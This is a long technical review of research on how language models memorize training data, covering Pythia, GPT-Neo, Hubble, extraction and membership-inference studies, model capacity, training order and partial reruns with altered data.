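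Suppose a training sequence opens with a software license. The researcher prompts the model with the first 32 tokens and compares the next 32 tokens it generates with tokens 33 to 64 of the license, position by position. If the model gets one token wrong, its memorization score is 31/32, or about 0.97, and the license does not count as memorized because that requires a score of 1.

This all-or-nothing rule makes the measure sensitive to small changes in accuracy. A model that got each token right 90% of the time, independently, would reproduce all 32 tokens only 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 98% accuracy, it would do so 52% of the time. Real scores don't follow this pattern. Scores for the 12B Pythia model have a large spike at exactly 1, which suggests that many memorized passages run well past the 32-token limit.

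### The rise with size

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorization in GPT-Neo models of four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Most passages in the Pile occur only a few times, so a uniform random sample of 50,000 sequences would contain almost no heavily repeated ones. The researchers therefore built a second sample that covers all levels of repetition evenly. For each whole number n, they drew 1,000 sequences that occur between 2^(n/4) and 2^((n+1)/4) times, up to about 900 repetitions. They did this for ten sequence lengths between 50 and 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 sequences. They then checked whether each model could produce the last 50 tokens of a sequence from the ones before.

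Across the four models, the share of memorized sequences rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of model size, by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of times a sequence was repeated and of the prompt length. The 6B model completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

A larger model might complete more texts because it is better at guessing. To check, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were not trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its score did not grow with size. The sequences it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. GPT-2 is an imperfect control, because the web pages it was trained on probably contained much less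 code and legal text than the Pile, which would make it worse at guessing those. But this difference seems unlikely to account for a gap of 34 points.

The slope of 19 points per tenfold increase in model size comes from a sample full of repeated text and shouldn't be applied to a whole corpus. In a uniform sample of 1,000-token sequences, the 6B model completed 7% and the 125M model 4%. The 19-point slope would give a difference of about 32 points for this 48-fold increase in size, not 3.

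As Biderman and colleagues pointed out, GPT-Neo models of different sizes also differ in their training data and its order, so a passage could have occurred more often in the 6B model's training than in the 125M model's. Pythia removes this uncertainty, and the next study shows that memorization still rises with size.

### Predicting what the largest model will memorize

Before an expensive training run, developers want to know whether the model will memorize particular sensitive texts. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether smaller Pythia models could be used to predict what the 12B model would memorize. They treated each text that a small model had memorized as a prediction that the 12B model would memorize it too. Precision is the share of these predictions that were correct, and recall is the share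 of the 12B model's memorized texts that the small model had also memorized.

| Pythia model | Precision | Recall | Implied share of training sequences memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.33% |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.49% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.69% |
| 1B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.89% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.97% |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 1.17% |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 1.46% |
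| 12B | – | – | 1.62% |

The paper reports a memorization rate of 1.62% for the 12B model, and the other rates are calculated from it. The number of texts memorized by both a smaller model and the 12B model equals the smaller model's total times its precision, and also the 12B model's total times the recall. Recall divided by precision is therefore the ratio of the smaller model's total to the 12B model's. The memorized share rises about fivefold over a 170-fold increase in parameters, or roughly 0.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

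Low recall matters because the two kinds of error have very different consequences. If a small model wrongly predicts that the large one will memorize a text, the developer may needlessly discard a cheap model. If it fails to predict that the large one will memorize a text, the developer pays for a full training run and gets a model that can leak that text. The 12B model memorized about 2.4 million of its 146 million training sequences, and the 1.4B model would have missed more than a million of them. A small model's failure to reproduce a text is therefore very poor evidence that a larger model will not memorize it.

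The 70M model's recall is low mostly because it memorized only 21% as many texts as the 12B model, which limited its recall to at most 0.21. It reached 0.197, so the texts it memorized are almost a subset of those the 12B model memorized. Biderman and colleagues use "emergent memorization" for texts that large models memorize with no earlier sign in smaller ones. The nested sets and the smooth rise in the table also fit a more gradual process, in which more texts pass the strict 32-token threshold as models get larger. If so, a graded measure such as the probability of the correct continuation might predict memorization better.

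Early checkpoints of the 12B model predicted what the finished model would memorize no better than small models did. Their recall was 0.50 after 16% of training and 0.81 after 72%. Precision at 16% was about 0.92, so roughly 8% of the texts memorized by then were no longer memorized at the end. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints, but the researchers found an error in their analysis code and changed their conclusions. They found that for compute budgets above about a tenth of the full run, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use that much compute. Results were very similar for the deduplicated Pythia models.

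Later work suggests that early prediction may be more feasible. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracks the loss on sampled texts as well as exact reproduction. It reports that memorized and unmemorized texts separate much earlier in Pythia's training than the 2023 study indicated. Much of the memorization develops before step 10,000, when the models' grasp of basic grammar first levels off.

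The 6.9B model's recall of 0.795 is also hard to judge without knowing how much two 12B models would overlap in what they memorize. Pythia has only one standard run at that size. If a second run with a different seed memorized only 90% of the same texts, the 6.9B model would be a fairly good predictor.

### Position in the training order

The Pythia team expected models to memorize texts seen late in training more often than those seen early, because models have less time to absorb the late texts into their general knowledge. If that were true, developers could protect sensitive texts by placing them early in training.

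To test this, Biderman and colleagues went through the training data in order and counted the memorized sequences in each group of 512. If memorized texts occur at random and at a constant rate, these counts follow a Poisson distribution:

P(m) = λ^m e^(−λ) / m!

Here m is the number of memorized sequences in a group, and λ is the average number. With 1.62% of sequences memorized, λ is about 8.3, and most groups should contain between 5 and 11. The observed counts for the 12B model matched the best-fitting Poisson distribution very closely, whether or not the training data was deduplicated. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization. They still advise putting worrying texts at the beginning, so that developers can check for memorization before the run is finished.

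The plot can rule out a large effect of position but is a weak test for a modest one, because it compares the distribution of counts and ignores the order of the groups. If the average had risen steadily by about a fifth over the run, from 7.5 to 9.1, the variance of the counts would have been only about 3% larger than under a constant average, which is easy to miss on a plot. Comparing the rates in the first and last tenths of training would be a more direct test.

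Repetition is a bigger problem because many memorized texts have copies scattered throughout the corpus, so the position of any one copy matters little. Position could still matter for texts that occur only once, which are the most important ones for privacy.

### Output without a training prompt

Prompting a model with its own training data makes memorized text much easier to recover. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, instead measured how much training text models produce after short, generic prompts. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched for 50-token strings that occur word for word in its training data. For models with unpublished data, they searched a 9-terabyte collection of public datasets. They use "extractable" only for text recovered this way and call text recovered with training-data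 prompts "discoverable".

| Family | Sizes compared | Share of output that was memorized | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4B → 6.9B | 0.45% → 0.55% | 811,000 → 1,281,000 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3B → 6B | 0.16% → 0.22% | 365,000 → 591,000 |
| RedPajama | 3B → 7B | 0.77% → 1.44% | 1,597,000 → 2,900,000 |
| OPT | 1.3B → 6.7B | 0.03% → 0.09% | 39,000 → 109,000 |
| Falcon | 7B → 40B | 0.07% → 0.12% | 102,000 → 199,000 |
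| LLaMA | 7B → 65B | 0.29% → 0.79% | 628,000 → 2,935,000 |

In every family, the larger model produced more memorized text, but the differences between families were greater than the differences between sizes within a family. Pythia 1.4B produced more than twice as many distinct memorized strings as GPT-Neo 1.3B, although both were trained on the Pile. Making Pythia five times larger increased its number of strings by only 58%.

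Nasr and colleagues suggest that OPT memorizes little because it was trained for too short a time. That doesn't explain the difference from Pythia well, since both families trained on about 300 billion tokens. OPT's developers deduplicated its data, which probably reduced memorization. The public collection may also lack some of OPT's training text, in which case the search would miss some of what OPT memorized. In earlier prompted tests by Carlini and colleagues, the 66B OPT model also reproduced less of the Pile than the 125M GPT-Neo model did.

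A billion tokens is also too small a sample to rank models reliably. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more distinct memorized strings than the 6B GPT-Neo model, but it began to repeat them sooner, and the larger model overtook it with enough output. The researchers estimated how many more strings would appear using the Good–Turing method, which infers the chance that the next memorized string will be new from how often the strings so far have occurred. The method gave a lower bound of about 3.6 million strings for the 6B model, and generating 500 times more text produced over 30 million.

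Measuring memorization with only training-text prompts or only generic prompts misses some of the text that a model can reproduce. Generic prompts recovered a little over a third of the test sequences that the 6B GPT-Neo model reproduced when prompted with training text. About a quarter of the sequences recovered with generic prompts had not counted as memorized in the test that used training text as prompts.

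Newer model families show the same pattern. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the memorized share rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size in Pythia, the OLMo generations and other families, but the share differs widely between families. It is nearly 10% in StarCoder, a family trained on code, and lowest in the first OLMo models, though even a low share of a very large corpus can be a lot of text.

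### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) sorts the texts memorized by the deduplicated Pythia models into three categories. Recited texts have at least six duplicates in the corpus, as license terms and Bible verses often do. Reconstructed texts follow a simple template, such as a repeated phrase or a list of rising numbers, so a model could complete them without having seen them before. Recollected texts are those that fit neither category.

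Recited texts were the majority for every model. Recollected texts rose from 4.49% of the total for the 70M model to 11.34% for the 12B. Combined with the precision and recall figures for the deduplicated models, these shares imply that the number of recollected texts grew about elevenfold, while the number of other texts grew about fourfold. This is probably the most worrying part of the size trend for privacy, since personal details are more likely to be in rare texts than in licenses.

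However, "recollected" is a leftover category. Many of the texts in it are legal or religious passages that resemble common ones without matching them exactly, and much of the code follows templates too irregular for the researchers' simple rules to detect. The researchers also left out the 160M model because its list of memorized texts looked abnormal, possibly because of a bug.

Prashanth and colleagues also found that each extra copy of a text made memorization more likely when the text had fewer than six copies, but further copies hardly changed the chance after that. Rare texts were less likely to be memorized if they contained unusual tokens.

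*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite trend. As models grow, they reproduce more sequences, but the share that the metric counts as true memorization generally falls. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at producing a passage from common or nearly identical text. Both results can be correct, because Prashanth and colleagues classify a text by how rare it is in the corpus, and a rare text can still be easy to guess. But the paper's explanation makes the GPT-2 control less reassuring, because GPT-2 models showed no growth in lucky guesses only up to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may well be different.

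### Probabilities and whole books

The standard test for memorization takes only the most probable token at each step, so it can miss training text that the model is still likely to produce. If a model gives the correct continuation a 40% chance and another continuation 45%, the test doesn't count the text as memorized, although a user who asked several times would probably get it. Probabilistic extraction calculates the chance that the model generates the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For a 50-token continuation, that chance is 61% if each token has a probability of 99%, and about 0.5% if each has a probability of 90%.

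Models can assign high probability to predictable text that wasn't in their training data, which makes it hard to decide how high a probability indicates memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets the threshold using control texts that weren't in the training data. In a test on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, it used 4,988 controls and a threshold that at most about 0.08% of unseen texts should pass. Subtracting that percentage from the share of training texts above the threshold gives a calibrated memorization rate. Surprisingly, the rate was higher for 50-token continuations than for 10-token ones, likely because short continuations are often easy to guess, so the controls also score high and raise the threshold.

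This method improves on the GPT-2 comparison because the same model scores both the training texts and the controls. A 32B model that predicts text better will also assign higher probabilities to the controls, which raises its threshold.

Probabilistic methods have also changed estimates for books. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), studies found that open-weight models had memorized certain copyrighted books far more thoroughly than researchers had thought, in some cases enough to reconstruct almost the whole text. These results cover particular books in particular models, so they are weak evidence about the average book. Famous books also circulate online in many copies and quotations, and without access to the training data, nobody can count how often they appeared in it.

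### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

A model can carry traces of a text without being able to reproduce it. Membership inference attacks, which Hayes and colleagues studied, try to detect such traces. Their score, the AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks on Pythia models. On the Pile as a whole, the best attack score against the deduplicated models rose from 0.511 at 70M parameters to 0.558 at 12B. GitHub code was the only category in which any attack scored above 0.6, and scores there peaked at 2.8B.

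Duan and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the models processing a huge corpus only about once during training. The attacks worked better on other models that had repeated their data more often. Training and test texts also overlap heavily. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word strings in the unused Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data, so it is debatable whether such articles count as unused.

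Attacks were also clearly more successful on texts from the last 100 training steps before a checkpoint. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that a text's position in the training order has no effect. Recent texts may leave a trace that fades during later training and is too faint to produce word-for-word recitation.

Even small differences between the training and comparison texts can make an attack look better than it is. For one popular benchmark, a classifier with no access to the model could separate old Wikipedia articles from new ones by their words alone. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using Pythia's known data order. It took the deduplicated models at step 97,000, shortly before the second pass over the data, and compared texts they had already processed with texts they had not. Because the order is random, the two groups should be alike,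 and classifiers given only the text indeed scored between 0.490 and 0.505.

On this cleaner test, none of six attacks did significantly better than chance at any of five model sizes from 70M to 2.8B. But the standard error was about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed an attack with a true score of 0.52. Wang and colleagues also didn't test Pythia above 2.8B or include the attack that had worked best for Duan and colleagues, which compares the target model with a reference model. The slight rise with size in the earlier study may therefore be real.

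*OLMo-Detect* (2026) extends the comparison to larger models. The average AUC was 0.56 at 1B, 0.58 at 7B, 0.60 at 13B and 0.61 at 32B. If this is an effect of size, it is small and levels off. The OLMo 2 models also differ in training tokens and late training stages, so size may not be the only cause. Purpose-built mathematics data was much easier to detect than any other data.

Weak membership inference is consistent with the extraction results. An AUC averages over all texts, most of which leave almost no trace in the model, while extraction finds the small fraction that the model has memorized. Hayes and colleagues used much stronger attacks, which still had AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings, and they caution that success at membership inference isn't related to other privacy measures in a simple way. A model can therefore output someone's phone number even if membership inference against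 it has a low AUC.

### Repetition, simplicity and size

Pythia gives good evidence that larger models memorize more of the same text, although training settings also differ between sizes. It can't show why a model memorized a particular passage, because passages that occur often also tend to be formulaic. A model might memorize a license, for example, because it is repeated thousands of times or because it is full of stock phrases.

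Carlini and colleagues repeated their study on T5, a family of models that fill in missing words. T5 was more likely to memorize sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times than sequences that occurred 159 to 196 times. The difference was statistically significant, but it isn't good evidence that repetition sometimes reduces memorization, because the less frequent group consisted mostly of blank space, which is very easy to predict.

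Deduplication experiments change repetition more directly. A model trained on the original corpus had memorized 3.6% of the sequences that occurred in it fewer than 35 times, while a model trained on a deduplicated version had memorized 1.2% of them. This is strong evidence that repetition increases memorization on average, although removing duplicates also changes the mix of text.

In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), researchers continued training several Pythia models on the same new text, and the larger ones memorized it faster, on average over three seeds. *How much do language models memorize?* offers a reason for such a difference, estimating that a model can store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. For the 12B Pythia model, that comes to roughly 0.14 bits per training token, far too little to store most of the corpus word for word. A larger model can store more, but the limit doesn't determine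 whether a passage is memorized because it is frequent or because it takes little space.

Separating these causes requires randomly choosing which passages appear in the training data and how often, as was done for Hubble.

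## Randomly inserted text and the causes of memorization

If researchers randomly choose how many times each text appears in the training data, the texts with 64 copies are on average no simpler or better known than the texts with none. If the model predicts the repeated texts better, the repetition must be the cause, unless the difference is due to chance.

If Y(k) is a model's score on a text that appeared k times in training, the effect of k copies is the average of Y(k) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both scores for the same text in the same model, but inserting texts at random makes it possible to estimate the average difference, because the texts left out score, on average, about what the inserted ones would have scored if the model had not been trained on them.

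### How Hubble inserts its texts

Wei and colleagues designed Hubble around randomly inserted text. They trained four of its eight core models on "standard" data and the other four on "perturbed" data, which includes the inserted texts.

The insertions simulate three risks. For copyright, they include passages from popular and obscure books, recent Wikipedia articles, and sentences that each have a paraphrase; for privacy, invented biographies, court records and chat logs; and for test contamination, benchmark questions with their answers. Most collections use 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies of a text, and the smaller ones only 0, 1, 16 or 256. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token one. The perturbed models did no worse than the standard ones on general benchmarks.

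To insert a text, the software picks one of the standard run's 2,048-token sequences. It places the text between two documents, with end-of-document markers around it, and trims the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the new text. No sequence gets more than one insertion, so the rest of the data stays almost identical to the standard run. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the longer insertions, because a text meant to have zero copies might otherwise have appeared in the training data.

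The standard models can be used to check the random selection of texts for insertion. They trained on none of these texts, so a membership inference attack on them should not be able to distinguish the texts chosen for insertion from those left out. On the 8B standard model, the attack's AUC was close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing: 0.507 on passages from obscure books, 0.499 on biographies and 0.502 on MMLU questions.

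Each perturbed run contains thousands of small experiments, and one insertion could affect the model's score on another. Wei and colleagues therefore trained three more 1B models, each with the insertions for only one risk. Each model behaved like the full perturbed model on the texts inserted into its training data, so insertions for different risks interfered little with each other.

Random assignment failed for one test set, though. ELLie tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out, and many of its questions share the same first sentence, so some questions in the zero-copy group had near-duplicates that were inserted 16 times. The standard models scored close to zero on ELLie, but the perturbed models answered more than half of the "unseen" questions correctly. Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie can't be used to study dilution. The invented biographies have a milder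 version of this problem because they all follow one template, and the perturbed models assign higher probability even to unseen biographies than the standard models do. Comparing seen and unseen biographies within one model cancels out the template's effect.

### Copies, size and dilution

The table gives AUCs for an attack that uses only a model's loss on each text to distinguish inserted texts from texts left out. All the scores are for perturbed models trained on 500 billion tokens.

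| Copies | Obscure books, 1B | Obscure books, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU, 1B | MMLU, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

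On the book passages, the 8B model after 16 copies scores almost exactly the same as the 1B model after 64. In the same comparison, the 8B model does slightly worse than the 1B model on biographies and better on MMLU. So making the model about seven times larger has roughly the same effect as quadrupling the number of copies.

The evidence is stronger for the effect of copies than for the effect of size. The lottery assigned copies to thousands of texts, but the effect of size comes from comparing one 1B run with one 8B run, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of it. The 8B model is also deeper, with 36 layers to the 1B model's 16. When Wei and colleagues trained 1B models with 8, 16 and 32 layers at a constant parameter count, the deeper ones memorized slightly more, so depth may explain a little of the apparent effect of size.

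Training on more text, by contrast, reduced memorization, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. On nearly every task in all three domains, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion with the same insertions. A text inserted 256 times appears about once every 190 steps in the shorter run and once every 930 in the longer one, so the model in the longer run has more time to forget it between copies.

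The Hubble paper concludes that the risk of memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. Finding less memorization when the same number of copies is spread through a larger corpus doesn't establish that. If only relative frequency mattered, using five times as many copies in a run five times as long would have to restore the original level of memorization. Comparing 16 copies in the short run with 64 in the long one, a fourfold increase, would come close to testing this. The effect of relative frequency probably also depends on the behavior being studied, since poisoning experiments have found that the number of planted documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the corpus grows.

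### What the models memorized in each domain

For copyright, the number of copies needed to detect memorization depends heavily on the measure. In the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made a statistically significant difference to the loss, but word-for-word reproduction didn't rise detectably until 16 copies. The paraphrases give a particularly clean test because the researchers randomly chose which of two sentences with the same meaning went into training. Models began to prefer the one they had trained on after as few as four copies. A book's popularity mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 1B models memorized passages from popular and obscure books about equally, and the 8B models favored the popular ones only slightly.

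How much personal information an attacker can extract from a model depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. After training on 16 copies of an invented biography, the same 8B model supplied a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name. Results also varied by type of detail. For heavily repeated biographies, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens could pick the right email address from 15 similar ones 86% of the time. Models could complete a person's long ID code from the text before it, but not from the name alone.

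Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When the prompt included all but one detail, the 8B model trained on paraphrases chose the missing detail with 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the one trained on exact copies. But when the prompt included only the name, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve from an unfamiliar prompt, which matters because personal details on the web rarely appear in identical sentences.

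The chat logs tested for a less direct leak. Each speaker had a persona that never appeared in the training data. For chats with 64 copies in that data, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time when given the persona. When given the username, it picked the right persona at close to the 10% rate expected from guessing.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The models were mostly memorizing individual questions. Performance on unseen questions from the same benchmarks improved only slightly on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings. WinoGrande pairs each question with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer, and the perturbed models did worse on the counterparts of questions they had trained on than on completely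 unseen questions. Training on paraphrased MMLU questions left accuracy on the originals at chance.

Hubble's inserted texts average about 100 tokens, always appear whole, and repeat word for word in the core models' training data. Real copies of a news story or an address have different surrounding text and small edits, so 16 copies in Hubble may not be equivalent to 16 copies on the web. The models are also base models, and later training could make memorized text either harder or easier to extract.

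### A lottery already present in Pythia

Random insertion requires new training runs, and Hubble's 8B models are expensive. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used existing models instead. Pythia's training software had shuffled the data, so the step at which a text appeared was random. For texts never used in training, they used the Pile's validation set, after confirming with the Pythia team that it had been excluded.

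They used a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

1. Take a group of texts that the model trained on at about the same step, and measure their average log-probability at the last checkpoint before that step.
2. Measure the same texts again at a later checkpoint.
3. Measure the validation texts at the same two checkpoints.
4. Subtract the validation texts' improvement from the training texts' improvement.

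Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Average log-probability of a sequence | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts trained on between the checkpoints | −4,300 | −4,180 | +120 |
| Validation texts | −4,350 | −4,240 | +110 |
| Estimated memorization | | | +10 |

Most of the improvement would have happened anyway, because the model was getting better at predicting text in general. Only the remaining 10 points come from training on those texts. The validation texts start 50 points lower, but that doesn't matter as long as both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. This is the method's main assumption, and random order makes it plausible. The method also assumes that a text has no effect on the model before the model trains on it, which is harder to dispute.

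Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the deduplicated Pythia models at six sizes from 70M to 12B. They sampled 100 training sequences from every thousand steps, along with 2,000 validation sequences, and based the main results on the first pass over the data. They excluded the 2.8B model because its checkpoints appeared not to match the documented data order, which could also affect other studies that rely on that order.

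Larger models memorized the text more strongly and retained more of what they memorized. The 70M model showed an immediate effect but no detectable lasting one. In the larger models, the effect leveled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. The 12B model's pattern of memorization over training was fairly predictable from the 410M model, but less predictable from the 70M and 160M models, whose training was unstable. Predicting this average pattern is much easier than predicting which texts the 12B model will reproduce verbatim, and small models missed a large share of those texts.

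The method uses natural text and more model sizes than Hubble, but it estimates only an average effect for each group of texts. It can't show whether a model memorized a particular text, or whether a small average effect comes from weak memorization of every text or strong memorization of a few. It also can't vary the number of copies of a text.

### How much a model can store

*Capacity* is another possible reason why larger models memorize more. *How much do language models memorize?* measured it on random strings, because a model can't predict these from general knowledge and has to store them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits of information and a string carries 704. For N strings,

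bits stored = 704 × N − the model's total loss on them, in bits.

The researchers trained small models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The amount each model stored rose until it reached a plateau nearly proportional to its number of parameters. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83 bits per parameter.

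The figure depends a lot on the set-up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated about 2 bits per parameter for facts repeated 1,000 times in training, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combined the two results into a range of 2 to 4. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in its own experiments with random labels.

Filling this capacity also takes a great deal of repetition, while most pretraining text gets only one pass. In one test, after a million training steps on 8 million strings (about 256 passes over the data), the model had still stored only a little over half as much as it did from smaller sets.

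Lack of capacity is therefore a poor explanation for the differences in Hubble. Judging by the number of texts at each level of repetition, the insertions contain only about 4 million distinct tokens. Stored uncompressed at 16 bits each, they would take up less than 2% of the 1B model's capacity, assuming 3.6 bits per parameter. But the model also uses those parameters to learn the rest of the corpus, and a larger model may lose less of each text while it learns others.

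On real text without duplicates, *How much do language models memorize?* found that memorization of individual texts rose to a limit and then declined as the dataset grew. With enough data, models completed training texts no more often than unseen ones, so their remaining successes came from good guessing. The paper also fitted a law that predicts how well a simple loss-based attack can detect training texts. For a 1.5B model trained on 171 million examples, the law predicted a score of 0.55, close to chance, and the measured score was 0.546. The law was less accurate for a 124M model with a mid-range predicted score of 0.75, where the measured score was 0.657.

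If those examples had 64 tokens each, as in the runs used to fit the law, 171 million of them come to only about 7 tokens per parameter. Hubble's 8B model had about 60 tokens per parameter when trained on 500 billion tokens, and texts that appeared once were almost undetectable. But the law describes data in which every text is unique. When a text appeared 64 times, the attack on that model was almost perfect, so a huge corpus protects the average text much better than it protects a repeated one.

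### Does early text fade?

In the Pythia study from the previous section, a text's position in the training order made no visible difference to whether the 12B model recited it. Position did matter in Hubble's timing runs, in which Wei and colleagues trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of each run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than the regular perturbed model, whose copies were spread over the whole run.

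Intermediate checkpoints show the forgetting directly. For Wikipedia passages and paraphrases with 256 copies, memorization scores rose while copies were still appearing in the training data, peaked after the last copy, and then fell.

Lesci and colleagues also found that, at the end of the first pass, texts seen late in training had left the strongest traces, while many earlier ones had left no detectable trace. Yet the immediate effect of training on a text was larger early in the run. They attribute this to the high learning rate, which changes the parameters a lot and so imprints a text strongly but also overwrites what came before. Neither study can separate the effect of the time since a text appeared from the effect of the learning rate when it appeared, because both change together over the run. Inserting texts at different points within a long stretch of constant learning rate would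 help separate them.

Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. The Pythia test counted only exact recitation, and most of the recited texts had copies spread throughout training. In Hubble's timing runs, every copy appeared within a single window. Hubble's regular perturbed model is a better match for Pythia in how the copies were spread.

The results also depend on how sensitive the measure is. Lesci and colleagues used log-probability, which can detect memorization far too weak for the model to recite the text. When they instead measured the share of tokens predicted correctly, most of the immediate effect disappeared for the 410M model. They suggest that the different measures and statistical methods explain their disagreement with the Pythia result. Model size may also contribute, since the Pythia test used a 12B model, Hubble's timing runs used 1B models,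 and larger models forget less. A timing run at 8B would show how much of the forgetting remains at that size.

Wei et al. and Lesci et al., like the Pythia team, recommend placing sensitive text early in training, but their reason is that they expect the model to forget it. Forgetting depends on the text not appearing again later. Moving one web page with someone's phone number to the start of training does little good if the number also appears on twenty other pages in the shuffled data.

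## Repeating part of a training run with changed data

Hubble trained every model from scratch. A researcher who only wants to know the effect of changing the data late in training can instead reuse most of an existing run and repeat only part of it.

### The procedure

1. Load a checkpoint together with the state of the optimizer. Adam bases each update on running averages of recent gradients. These are stored separately from the model's weights, so the suite has to provide both. The learning rate also has to continue from the same point in its schedule.
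2. Rebuild the batches that the original model processed after that checkpoint. This requires the tokenized data, its exact order and the program that feeds it to the model.
3. Change one feature of the text. If the new text is longer than the old, something else has to go, so that the batches stay the same size.
4. Resume training to the end of the original run, with the original code and settings.
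5. Give the changed and unchanged models the same tests. The suite already contains the finished unchanged model, which saves the compute of training one.

Restarting training without the saved optimizer state can produce a false result. In a side experiment in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) reset the optimizer state, and training was unstable for the first steps. Facts they inserted only once, at the start, then had an unusually weak effect on the model. The researchers attribute this to the reset, not to how models learn facts.

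### Swapping pronouns in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues used partial reruns to test whether the frequency of gendered pronouns in the training data affects a model's gender bias. They repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the run, or about 10,000 steps) for the deduplicated Pythia models with 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%).

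By then the models were on their second pass through the deduplicated Pile, so they had already trained on the same text with its original pronouns. The experiment therefore shows how far a late change can override earlier training, not what a model would learn from a corpus that never contained the masculine pronouns.

The WinoBias score is the share of questions on which the model gives the more stereotyped pronoun a higher probability. The swap lowered this score at all four sizes, and in both reruns of the 1.4B model. The 6.9B model went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring anti-stereotyped ones. The effect grew with size, which Biderman and colleagues again attributed to larger models learning more complex relationships.

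A simpler explanation is that the models came to prefer "she" everywhere. This could account for part of the drop, but probably not for the 6.9B model's reversal to below 50%. If the questions cover male-dominated and female-dominated occupations equally, a model that always answers "she" scores 50%, because it gives the stereotyped answer for nurses and the opposite for mechanics.

The gender score on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, though these started out more biased. Performance hardly changed on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, so the swap did little damage to general language ability.

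The earlier doubts about the reliability of CrowS-Pairs apply here too. Biderman and colleagues suggest using Pythia's checkpoints and reruns to find out how consistently such tests measure bias. Without that information, it is hard to say how much of the difference between sizes is real. The WinoBias trend looks more convincing, but it also comes from only one rerun of 7% of training at each size.

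### Adding invented facts to OLMo

Pronouns appear throughout the training text, so the swap can't show what a model learns from a single passage. Chang and colleagues studied this by inserting descriptions of invented people, places and events into OLMo's training data. They resumed training the 1B and 7B models from three checkpoints each, after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and restored the optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

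The researchers generated 120 passages with GPT-4 and divided them into three groups of 40. The models trained on the first group ten times in identical wording, on the second ten times in different wordings, and on the third once. Repeated passages appeared every 100 steps. The researchers put each passage at the front of a training sequence and cut the same number of tokens from the end. After 1,000 steps, the models continued training on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

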